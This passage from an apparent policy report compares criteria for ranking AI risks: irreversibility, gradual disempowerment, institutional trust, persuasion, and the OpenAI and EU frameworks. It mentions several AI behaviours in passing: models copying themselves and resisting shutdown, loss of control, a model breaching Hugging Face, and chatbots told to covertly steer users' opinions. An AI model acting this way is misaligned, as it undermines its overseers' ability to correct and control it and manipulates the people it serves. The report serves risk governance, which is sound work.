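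The same comparison often favours precautions against the worst AI risks. The chip-tracking system could waste at most $1 billion, while an engineered pathogen could kill millions. The example assumes that nothing bad happens during the year of waiting. If postponing the system added even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths, that would mean 1,000 expected deaths, and few governments would accept that to save $500 million. For a safeguard against small, repairable frauds, though, waiting for better evidence could easily be the right choice.

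### A separate criterion or part of magnitude?

For most purposes, irreversibility should be counted as part of magnitude. Suppose two AI failures each do 5 units of harm a year. Engineers repair one after two years, for a total of 10, while the other continues for fifty years, for a total of 250. An agency that measures magnitude over fifty years has already scored the permanent failure 25 times higher. If it then doubles that score because the harm is permanent, it counts the extra forty-eight years of harm twice. Similarly, anyone who includes all future generations in the harm from extinction shouldn't add extra weight for irreversibility.

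If the agency measures only the first year, both failures score 5 and the scores don't show the difference between them. It should then extend the period or record how long each harm is likely to last. Saeri's survey partly shares this problem because it stops in 2030, although its severity scale puts authoritarian lock-in at the top level. A separate question about irreversibility, like those in OpenAI's and the EU's tests, is useful when the measure of magnitude would miss lasting harm.

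An easy way to check whether a magnitude score already includes irreversibility is to imagine that somebody could undo the harm next year at no cost. If the score would fall, it includes irreversibility at least in part; if not, irreversibility still needs to be counted.

Quasi-option value depends on the available decisions, so it doesn't belong in the magnitude score. Extinction is equally permanent whatever causes it, but waiting has an option value only if somebody can postpone a choice and learn something in the meantime. In discussing forests, the OECD similarly describes quasi-option value as a reminder to make decisions rationally, not a component of the forests' total economic value. For AI, this means first estimating how large the risk is, then using quasi-option value to decide when to release a model or build a safeguard.

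Harms that prevent people from correcting mistakes need particular care to avoid double counting. If a lasting dictatorship would stop anyone from fixing discriminatory software, the extra years of discrimination are an additional harm. An analyst can count them under the dictatorship or under discrimination, but not under both.

### Harms that become irreversible unnoticed

These ideas are easiest to apply to a single decision, such as whether to publish a model's weights. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process with no single decision point. In what they call gradual disempowerment, people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them, without any AI system needing to seize power.

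Kulveit's team starts from the claim that these systems serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Governments depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. If AI did most of this work, companies and governments could prosper without keeping ordinary people healthy, educated or content. The team compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which rely less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them.

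Using one system to repair another can backfire. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income. This protects people from poverty, but it makes them depend on the state for money when the state no longer needs their taxes. The companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

People may not notice their share of control shrinking, because each step can be an improvement. The economy grows, public services get faster and crime may fall. Each step also seems reversible. A city that lets software handle a few planning applications can easily take them back, but it can't do so fifteen years later, when the software handles all of them and the experienced planners have retired. No single decision would have looked irreversible, so a rule that applies only to irreversible decisions would never have stopped the process.

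The evidence for this scenario is mostly argument and historical analogy. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed stable for over a century despite enormous changes in technology, but Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines replaced particular tasks, whereas AI could replace nearly all of them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This is a weakness, because unemployed voters might well interrupt it. Opinions about the probability also vary widely. Kulveit's team quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity gradually hands over control and dies out as a result, which is far above the survey medians for extinction from AI of any kind.

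Better measurements could narrow this disagreement. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation, which could indicate whether people can still understand it. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows where the tipping points are. They also expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because countries and companies that ignore the limits would gain an advantage.

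For slow harms, the deadline for acting is more useful than the date on which the damage becomes obvious. Suppose an electricity company needs five years to train engineers who can run its grid without AI, and the last people able to teach them will retire in eight. The company has three years to start training replacements, even if the software never fails in that time.

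## Should loss of trust in institutions count as a criterion?

Trust in a court or a regulator can take years to rebuild, and losing it affects how well a society copes with other AI risks. If fewer people believe a health agency's warnings, an engineered virus will probably kill more people. This is a good reason to consider trust when ranking risks. But scoring it as a separate criterion can count the same harm twice, and some falls in trust do more good than harm.

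### Trust and trustworthiness

People trust an institution if they are willing to rely on it. It is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance, which usually means that it is competent, honest and concerned for the people who depend on it. Trust and trustworthiness can exist separately. Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, wrongly showed money missing from local branches. Courts trusted it and convicted more than 900 people who worked in those branches, largely based on its records. Conversely, people can refuse a safe vaccine because they don't believe a careful health agency's advice. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that societies should want well-placed trust, rather than simply more trust.

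Researchers usually measure trust with surveys. In the OECD's 2023 survey of 30 countries, people rated their trust in the national government from 0 to 10. About 39% gave a score of 6 or more and 44% gave 4 or less. Such answers reflect people's politics as well as their experience of government. In the United States, trust in the federal government typically rises among a new president's supporters and falls among opponents, even though most federal employees keep their jobs.

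Researchers can also measure trust through behaviour, by counting how many people get vaccinated, report crimes or follow an evacuation order, though people may comply because they fear a fine. None of this measures trustworthiness, which requires other evidence, such as audits, error rates and how often higher courts overturn a judge's decisions.

An experiment with chatbots shows that people's trust can be a poor guide to trustworthiness. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. Those whose chatbot promoted the theory ended up trusting AI more than those whose chatbot debunked it.

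### Loss of trust as a harm in itself

Losing trust can be bad even if no other harm follows. Someone who wrongly believes that the courts are corrupt may live in fear of them and never bring a valid claim. If half a country thinks an honest election was rigged, many of its citizens no longer feel that they govern themselves, even if the rightful winner takes office and nobody riots.

Some evidence suggests that people care about both how institutions handle AI and the damage it does. For the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), 1,000 Americans chose between pairs of statements about what would make AI safe for the public. Statements about oversight, understanding and governance did better on average than statements about any particular risk, including misuse. But participants didn't have to give anything up for good governance, and they may have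 wanted it only because it would reduce the other risks. The exercise also didn't measure how much they trusted existing institutions.

### Trust as a cause of other harms

Trust probably matters more for its effect on other risks than in itself. An entry in PromptRiskDB, an online database of AI risks, describes how content-selection algorithms could reduce trust in credible sources and leave societies less able to deal with pandemics and climate change.

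A simple model helps estimate the size of this effect. Let U be the harm that all AI risks would cause if no institution managed them, and m the share of that harm that institutions prevent. The remaining harm is U × (1 − m). Suppose U is 100 units a year and institutions prevent half, leaving 50. If people then lose trust and stop reporting incidents and following official advice, and the share prevented falls to 40%, 60 units remain. The loss of trust has added 10 units of harm a year across all the other risks.

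| Risk | Without institutions | Half prevented | 40% prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | 40 | 20 | 24 |
| Fraud | 30 | 15 | 18 |
| Cyberattacks | 20 | 10 | 12 |
| Discrimination | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 60 |

If a loss of trust increases every risk by a fifth, their order stays the same. The order can change if some risks depend on trust more than others. Controlling an outbreak requires millions of people to cooperate, whereas a few engineers can repair a security hole without the public's help. If fraud ranked first and pathogens second, a loss of trust that mainly affected public health could reverse their order.

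The model also suggests that a given fall in effectiveness increases the remaining harm by a larger proportion when institutions are more effective. If regulators prevent 95% of a harm, a fall of one percentage point raises what remains from 5% to 6%. That is a 20% increase, the same as in the table, where the share prevented fell by ten points.

It is hard to work out how far a fall in trust reduces m, but Covid-19 gives a rough idea. In a 2022 study in *The Lancet*, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared infection rates in 177 countries and territories. They calculated that there might have been 13% fewer infections worldwide if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, and 40% fewer if people trusted one another at least as much as Danes do. Both figures are valid only if trust caused the difference, and countries with high trust may also have had better governments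 or less crowded housing. If the figures are about right, trust in government matters a good deal during a pandemic, though less than trust between ordinary people.

### Counting the same loss twice

Suppose an agency updates its four risks to the values in the last column and then adds "erosion of trust" as a fifth item worth 10 units. Its list now sums to 70, although the total harm is only 60.

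The agency can avoid this in two ways. It can leave the 10 units with the four risks and score erosion of trust only for the harm it does in itself, say 3 units. Or it can restore the four risks to their earlier values and put all 13 units under erosion of trust. Both lists add up to 63, but erosion of trust comes last on the first, behind discrimination, and third on the second, ahead of cyberattacks. Its rank depends on where the agency counts the 10 units, so it is a poor guide to how important erosion of trust is.

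A funder can avoid the problem by comparing what each project would achieve. A project that fully prevented the loss of trust would save 13 units on either list, while one that halved fraud would save at most 9. If the two projects cost the same, the funder should choose the one that protects trust, even if "erosion of trust" is at the bottom of the list or missing from it.

The Delphi study probably contains some double counting of this kind. It lists loss of consensus reality as a separate risk, but the top level of its severity scale also includes a "global breakdown of truth and trust". An expert who expected an AI-designed virus or a flood of scams to destroy public trust could put points on that level for weapons or fraud. Another expert could count the same breakdown under loss of consensus reality. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that disinformation and the erosion of trust in institutions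 are linked.

### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 students to imagine 45 news events about a nuclear power plant near their homes and to rate how much each would change their trust in its managers. Bad news had far more effect than good news. A cover-up of a safety problem was among the most damaging events, while a year without safety problems did little to increase trust. Giving a board of local citizens the legal power to shut the plant down was one of the few events that strongly increased it.

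Slovic offered several explanations. People notice accidents and lies because they are definite events, while safe operation gives them nothing to notice. People also give bad news more weight than good news and find its sources more credible. Once they distrust an institution, they avoid it and interpret its later actions in the worst light, so they rarely see evidence that would change their minds.

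In a 2004 study, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Negative events again had more effect on trust than positive ones, but people with strong views mostly interpreted events to fit what they already believed. More people opposed the technology than supported it, so this alone would make bad news seem more powerful. The asymmetry also appeared among people without strong views, however, so prior beliefs don't explain all of it. In 2005, Mathew White and Richard Eiser found that the asymmetry depended on how specific the news was and how dangerous the hazard was. All these studies measured reactions to imagined events, so they can't show how long real distrust lasts.

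In the multiplier model, the harm a scandal adds depends heavily on how long recovery takes. Suppose unmanaged harm is 100 units a year and a scandal immediately lowers the share of harm prevented by 2 percentage points. If the share recovers steadily, the scandal adds about 1 unit of harm over a one-year recovery and about 10 units over a ten-year recovery.

### How a small event can do great damage

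In 1988, Roger Kasperson and colleagues, including Slovic, proposed a theory called the social amplification of risk. After an event does direct harm, news media, officials, campaigners and friends pass on information about it, which may make the event seem more or less serious. People react by avoiding a product, demanding new laws or losing trust in the authorities, and these reactions can spread to other companies and industries. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody directly, but it led to stricter regulation and stronger opposition to nuclear power across the United States.

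The effect of an event on trust depends largely on what people infer from it about other dangers. Suppose people think there is a 90% chance that courts miss only 1% of AI-generated fakes and a 10% chance that they miss 20%, so on average they expect courts to miss 2.9%. They then learn that a court accepted a fake recording in a randomly chosen case. The chance that courts miss 20% rises to 0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 69%, and the expected share of missed fakes rises to 14%. Everyone now has a good reason to trust courts less, even if the fake harmed only one defendant.

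However, news reports aren't a random sample of cases. Journalists report the one fake that fooled a judge but not the hundred that experts caught, so readers who treat that fake as typical will lose too much trust. "Amplification" can therefore be a reasonable response to new information or an overreaction, and the size of the public reaction doesn't show which.

Tests of the theory have given mixed results. When Ortwin Renn and colleagues analysed 128 hazardous events in 1992, public reactions were more closely related to how many people an event had exposed to danger than to how many it had harmed. This fits the theory, since a near miss can alarm people without injuring anyone. Lynn Frewer and colleagues compared survey data from before, during and after heavy British news coverage of genetically modified food in 1999. People saw the food as riskier during the coverage and less risky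 again afterwards, as the theory predicts. But their trust in regulators didn't change, so a scare about a technology does not necessarily damage trust in the institutions that oversee it.

Kasperson's theory is also hard to prove wrong, because it allows for risks to be either amplified or dampened. It can help identify how a small AI incident could do wider damage, but it can't predict which incidents will.

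### Fakes and the "liar's dividend"

Realistic fakes could also help liars, because a politician caught on a genuine recording can claim that it is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. In a study published in 2025, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals, and some then saw a made-up response in which the politician called the story misinformation.

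In the experiments, false denials increased support for the politician and worked better than an apology or silence. They worked mainly against written reports and had little effect against video. They also didn't reduce participants' general trust in the media. This is good evidence that liars can escape blame for particular scandals, but not that each lie makes people trust journalism less. The results for video could change as people get used to convincing fakes.

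An earlier British experiment found a more direct effect on trust. In a study published in 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 people versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The fake was more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to deceive them, and those who felt uncertain had less trust in news on social media. Their lower trust may be sensible caution about an unreliable source, and it doesn't show that people lost trust in newspapers, courts or electoral authorities.

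### Does AI weaken institutions from within?

The law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI damages universities, the press and the rule of law by changing how they work. Institutions depend on experts who exercise judgement, take responsibility for decisions and argue with one another. They say AI systems erode expertise, short-circuit decisions and isolate people, and so are likely to destroy these institutions even if nobody misuses AI. Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, attributes the conflict they describe between AI and institutions to the design of the systems.

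This argument is mostly about trustworthiness. If judges let AI draft their rulings and gradually stopped checking the drafts, the courts would become less reliable, but people might trust them as much as before, or more if cases moved faster. A survey of trust would not detect the damage, but m would fall in the multiplier model.

Hartzog and Silbey call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", which is much stronger than their argument supports. A court that uses AI to translate testimony might hear more people and make fewer mistakes, and a newsroom could use it to search documents that no reporter has time to read. The effect depends on which tasks institutions hand over and whether anyone checks the results. Assessors can still use their reasoning to choose useful measures, such as how often officials overrule an AI recommendation and whether junior staff still learn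 to do the work without AI.

### Covert persuasion

Another fear is that the companies behind popular chatbots could secretly steer public opinion. AI can certainly persuade people openly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

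Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested secret persuasion in everyday chatbot use. They gave 3,160 American voters access to a chatbot for several weeks, then instructed some of the chatbots to argue against the user's view on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. After eight weeks, this moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7). A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

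Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned. Those who did see the arguments still changed their minds far less than people who had the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is less convincing than a full discussion.

This result is reassuring about one kind of manipulation, but it concerns opinions about a policy, and Velez and colleagues didn't measure trust in the government, courts or press. They did measure trust in the chatbot, which hardly differed between the groups, although users of the covertly persuasive version found it slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. The experiment also didn't include a public scandal. Discovering that a major company had secretly tried to influence an election could damage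 people's trust far more than the persuasion did, as the theory of social amplification would suggest.

### Expert forecasts

Two risks in the Delphi study seem to concern trust. Loss of consensus reality was among the experts' most common worries, and they gave governance failure about a 14% chance of causing a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues define loss of consensus reality in terms of personalised misinformation that leaves people seeing only what fits their beliefs. This overlaps with loss of institutional trust but isn't the same, because people can disagree about facts and still accept a court's judgment. Governance failure means rules and oversight that don't keep pace with AI. It concerns how well institutions perform rather than how much people trust them, since a slow regulator may still be popular.

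The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel estimated the chance of an outcome closer to institutional collapse, in which more of the world's ten largest economies become authoritarian. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index already classes two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that at least two of those eight will also be classed as authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least three will.

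Without any assumption about AI progress, the median expert expected the number to stay at about two. A median forecast of no change is still compatible with a sizeable chance of something much worse. The change would also have to be very large, because the index runs from 0 to 10 and counts a country as authoritarian at 4 or below, and the United States scored 7.85 in 2024.

Forecasters who expected more authoritarian countries pointed to better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. None of these requires people to lose trust first. Measured trust could even rise under authoritarian rule, since surveys regularly report very high trust in government in China, where people may not feel free to answer honestly. The forecast is therefore a reason to worry about concentration of power and the loss of democratic checks. An agency that listed it under both "concentration of power"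 and "loss of trust" would count the same danger twice.

### Institutions that deserve less trust

If every fall in trust counts as harm, exposing a bad institution looks harmful too. Investigators who revealed the faults in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, rightly reduced trust in the Post Office. Public anger after a television drama in January 2024 helped persuade Parliament to overturn the convictions of sub-postmasters prosecuted using Horizon data.

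The criterion can allow for this by counting only two kinds of loss: people ceasing to rely on a reliable institution, and an institution becoming less reliable. In the multiplier model, a scandal that leads courts to check computer evidence properly raises m and therefore counts as a benefit. People will still disagree about which institutions are reliable. This is manageable for an electoral authority, whose counts others can audit, but much harder to resolve for the press, because there is no agreed test of good journalism.

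### An excuse for hiding bad news

Keeping an AI failure secret could damage public trust, even when officials justify the secrecy as a way to protect it. During the outbreak of BSE, or "mad cow disease", British ministers spent years reassuring the public that beef was safe. In March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from BSE. The official inquiry concluded that the campaign of reassurance was a mistake and that the public felt betrayed.

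Slovic's results suggest that secrecy usually backfires, because a cover-up destroys more trust than most of the problems it could hide. If admitting a failure reduces trust by 2 units and a discovered cover-up reduces it by 10, hiding the failure preserves more trust only if the chance of discovery is below 20%. An official may still be tempted to hide it, expecting to have left office before anyone finds out. A better safeguard is to score each failure by how much trust would be lost if everyone knew about it, so that an agency can't improve a risk's score by concealing it.

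### Other causes of falling trust

Trust was falling long before chatbots existed. In 1964, 77% of Americans said they trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time. By 1974, after the Vietnam War and Watergate, the share was 36%, and in the early 2020s it was around 20%. In Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, a review of Hartzog and Silbey's article also notes that trust in many kinds of institutions has plummeted year after year.

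A ranking of AI risks should therefore include only the part of the loss of trust that AI causes. If the share of harm prevented falls by 10 points and AI is responsible for a fifth of that, AI accounts for 2 of those points. Nobody yet has a good estimate of this fraction. Researchers could estimate it better by comparing similar courts or cities that adopt AI at different times, or by tracking trust before and after a local wave of fakes.

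Trust is just as worth protecting when AI is only one of the causes of its decline. If trust is already low, a fake video could be enough to make voters reject an honest count, and a funder may get good results from restoring trust even if AI did little to reduce it. But those benefits belong in an assessment of the project, not in the score for AI risk.

Uncertainty about causes also makes the criterion easy to abuse, because almost any group can say that the risk it cares about erodes trust. An agency can limit this by accepting only claims that specify an institution, how AI would harm it and what to measure. This rule would exclude "AI is destroying trust" but allow the claim that AI-generated fakes will lead judges to exclude genuine recordings, because researchers can count how often judges exclude recordings and check whether those recordings were real.

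## How do companies and governments combine the criteria?

An agency that judges AI risks by probability, magnitude, irreversibility and institutional trust needs a rule for combining these criteria. It could add up weighted scores, prioritise only the risks that pass every test in a set, sort risks into classes that call for different responses, or have a panel discuss the evidence and agree on a ranking. Companies and lawmakers have mostly chosen tests and lists, so their priorities depend heavily on how these are worded.

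### Weighted sums and screens

The agency calculates a weighted sum for each risk by scoring it on each criterion, multiplying each score by that criterion's weight and adding the results. Suppose it scores the four example risks from 1 to 5. One official gives 50% of the weight to probability, 30% to magnitude and 10% each to irreversibility and trust. Another gives 10% to probability, 50% to magnitude, 30% to irreversibility and 10% to trust.

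| Risk | Probability | Magnitude | Irreversibility | Trust | First official's total | Second official's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Fraud | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Concentration of power | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Synthetic media | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.4 | 2.8 |

The first official ranks fraud first, then synthetic media, then concentration of power, and the pathogen last. The second gets the reverse order from the same scores. If one risk scored at least as high as another on all four criteria, no choice of weights could put it lower, but the table contains no such pair. The agency could therefore reverse the order of any two risks by changing the weights.

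A weighted sum also adds probability to magnitude, whereas expected harm multiplies them. High scores on some criteria therefore make up for a low score on another, even when the low score should decide the result. For example, a disaster that everybody considers practically impossible might score 1, 5, 5 and 1. The second official would give it 4.2, the same as concentration of power, although its expected harm is close to zero.

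A screen doesn't allow this, because a risk has to pass every test. But screens can easily be too strict. If the agency demanded a score of at least 3 on every criterion, it would reject all four risks, because the pathogen and concentration of power score too low on probability, and fraud and synthetic media score too low on magnitude. Each extra test also adds another chance of wrongly rejecting a serious risk. If each of five tests wrongly rejected 10% of serious risks, independently of the others, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of serious risks would get through.

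### Sorting risks into classes

In the late 1990s the German Advisory Council on Global Change, which advises the German government, tried a different approach to environmental risks. Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn developed it further and arrived at nine criteria:

- the extent of the damage
- its probability
- how uncertain both estimates are
- how widely the damage spreads
- how long it lasts
- whether anyone can reverse it
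- how long it takes to appear
- whether some people bear the risk while others get the benefits
- how much public conflict the risk provokes

Even scoring each of the nine criteria only as high or low would give 512 possible profiles. An early report on the scheme, *Prometheus unbound*, used eight criteria and reduced the combinations to six classes, based on whether a risk was extreme on any criterion. A risk with one extreme feature therefore gets attention even if it is mild in other respects. The classes are named after figures from Greek myth, and *A new and better way of classifying and managing risks* matches them to three kinds of response.

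| Class | Typical features | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Enormous damage, low and well-known probability | Large dams | Based on estimates of the risk |
| Cyclops | Damage largely known, probability unknown | Earthquakes | Based on estimates, with more precaution |
| Pythia | Damage and probability both unknown | BSE in its early years | Precaution |
| Pandora | Widespread, lasting damage that nobody can reverse | Long-lived chemical pollutants | Precaution |
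| Cassandra | Likely and severe, but a long time coming | Gradual climate change | Public discussion, to get people to act |
| Medusa | Little harm expected, but much public alarm | Electromagnetic fields | Public discussion, to build confidence |

An engineered pathogen looks like a Cyclops, since people know roughly how bad a pandemic can be but not how likely an engineered one is. Concentration of power could be a Cassandra because it is slow, or a Pandora because it may be permanent. Synthetic media might be a Pythia to someone who fears for the courts, or a Medusa to someone who thinks the public is overreacting. Ordinary fraud doesn't fit any class well, because it is frequent and familiar and does limited harm to each victim.

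The classes help people choose a response. More forecasting may be worthwhile for a Damocles risk, but it won't help much with a Cassandra risk that people already expect and ignore. However, the scheme doesn't help a funder decide whether to pay for work on a Cyclops or a Pandora risk first. Risks that spread from one part of society to another also fit the scheme less neatly. Klinke and Renn (2006), in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, describe such risks as highly complex, uncertain and ambiguous, with ripple effects, and argue that they overextend established risk management. Most of the AI risks in dispute fit that description.

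### Ranking by discussion

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed a method in which panels combine the criteria. The organisers define the risks and choose the relevant attributes, such as expected deaths, the worst single event and how well scientists understand the danger. They then summarise each risk in a standard format so that everybody works from the same facts. Participants rank the risks alone, discuss them in a group, agree on a group ranking and then revise their own.

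The method uses a weighted sum only to check participants' rankings. Participants first rank the risks by overall judgement. They also say how much each attribute matters to them, and the organisers calculate the ranking that those weights imply. Someone who ranked bus accidents low but gave most of the weight to expected deaths might find that the two rankings conflict, and could then change either their original ranking or the weights.

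In 2001 the team published a test with 218 risk managers, who ranked health and safety risks to pupils at an imaginary middle school. The two kinds of ranking were reasonably consistent, and participants were satisfied with how their groups had made decisions. Individuals and groups produced similar rankings even where they disagreed about how important the attributes were. This suggests that people may be able to agree on priorities without settling every argument about weights.

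Agreement was lower for one set of risks that the team had chosen to differ more widely in their attributes. AI risks would probably be even harder to agree on. An organiser can look up how many children die in bus accidents, but a summary sheet on concentration of power would have guesses or blanks in most of its boxes, and whoever filled them in would have a lot of influence over the result. Even so, giving everyone the same summaries would prevent some of the disagreements that arise when experts rely on whatever they already know about each risk, as they did in the Delphi study.

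### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI uses a screen to decide which dangerous capabilities to test for before it releases a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, requires a capability to create a risk that meets five criteria before the company tracks it:

- *Plausible*: somebody can identify a chain of causes leading from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of the model that closely track the potential for that harm.
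- *Severe*: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- *Net new*: people could not already cause this outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of perpetrator, using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

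Plausibility is the only test that concerns probability, and it sets no minimum, so a route to disaster with a one-in-a-million chance could pass as easily as one with a one-in-ten chance. The measurability test concerns what the model can do, not the damage it could cause. For biological weapons, OpenAI checks whether a model gives useful help at five stages, from the first idea to releasing the weapon. It tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, so it first measures roughly what the model could do without safeguards, and assesses the safeguards afterwards.

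The "net new" test sensibly compares each model with the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI instead compared it with the tools available when it was assessed, any harm that AI had already made easier would stop counting as new. The final test is less strict than it looks because a harm only has to be sudden or impossible to repair, not both.

Three categories currently meet the criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each, OpenAI sets a "High" level, at which it must have adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" level, at which it must also have them during development. Five other capabilities are "research categories", which OpenAI studies without applying the full procedure. They include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and to help with nuclear or radiological weapons. Nuclear weapons are obviously severe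 enough to qualify. The obstacle is mainly measurement, since OpenAI explains that their development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context".

OpenAI seems to have applied the same test more generously to self-improvement. One measure of the Critical level is whether a model makes AI research go five times as fast as in 2024. This speed can be measured, but OpenAI describes the harm that might follow as "hard-to-predict", so it is unclear how closely the harm is related to the speed. There are still good reasons to watch self-improvement, including the worries of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed. But its inclusion suggests that OpenAI relies more on judgement when screening risks than its list of five tests implies.

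### What happened to persuasion

The first version of the framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. The second version drops persuasion. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will handle it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

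OpenAI writes that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" without specifying which criteria they fail. Persuasion can be measured, as the experiment by Velez and colleagues showed, but it is much harder to connect a persuasive chatbot to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Severity is therefore a likely reason for the exclusion, as is the lack of a measurement that tracks severe harm instead of changed opinions. A shift in public opinion is also not sudden, and it may be reversible.

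OpenAI also argues that many of these problems need society-wide solutions, and mentions its support for a technical standard that records where content came from and for state laws on the subject. This is reasonable up to a point, because laboratory tests can't show how an electorate will react to a million conversations. But they can't fully predict the damage from cyberattacks either, since that depends on how well hospitals and power companies defend themselves, and OpenAI still tracks cyberattacks.

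### Does the framework guarantee anything?

OpenAI wrote the five tests, applies them and decides how to respond to the results. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the group's advice. A board committee oversees those decisions.

Coggins and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, distinguished what OpenAI's framework demands from what it requests, encourages or allows. They found that it requests evaluation of a small minority of AI risks and demands evaluation of none. It doesn't guarantee evaluators the resources, time or independence they would need. It also allows the chief executive to release a model with dangerous capabilities unilaterally, especially if other developers have released such models.

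Parts of this criticism are too harsh. Coggins and colleagues object that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "Medium" capabilities for harm, but the second version of the framework no longer uses that level, and their example, the persuasion rating of the o1 model, dates from the first. Their underlying point still holds, since a model below the High level doesn't trigger the framework's safeguards. The clause about competitors also limits when OpenAI may relax its requirements. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, publicly admit the change, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. However, OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions.

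A forum post from the time of the update, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do about Critical capabilities. For these, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. Some work on Astra met the new security requirements, but a significant number of other tasks remained paused. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating under the April 2025 framework, the first time the company had given any model that rating.

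So the company did slow down, and it reports great cost and delays to its research. OpenAI attributes the slowdown partly to the Critical rating and partly to the incident in which one of its models breached Hugging Face. Coggins and colleagues are right that nobody could have relied on the slowdown in advance. OpenAI was still designing the safeguards when it already had a model that needed them, and it has announced that it will change the framework again. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that the company disbanded the team responsible for the framework in July 2026, which OpenAI denies.

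### The EU's list

The European Union (EU) starts from a list of risks. Its AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code specifies four such risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
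- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs among large populations or important decision-makers

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies that sign the code must always assess these four risks and must also look for others. To find them, companies use Appendix 1 of the code, which covers risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include privacy, the environment, democratic processes and concentration of power.

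The appendix then lists three essential characteristics of a systemic risk. The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models; it has a significant impact on the EU market; and that impact can spread at scale across the value chain (the businesses and users that build on a model). Six other characteristics are only "contributing". The risk may grow with a model's capabilities or with its number of users, materialise faster than anyone can respond, set off other risks, let a few people do disproportionate damage, or be difficult or impossible to reverse.

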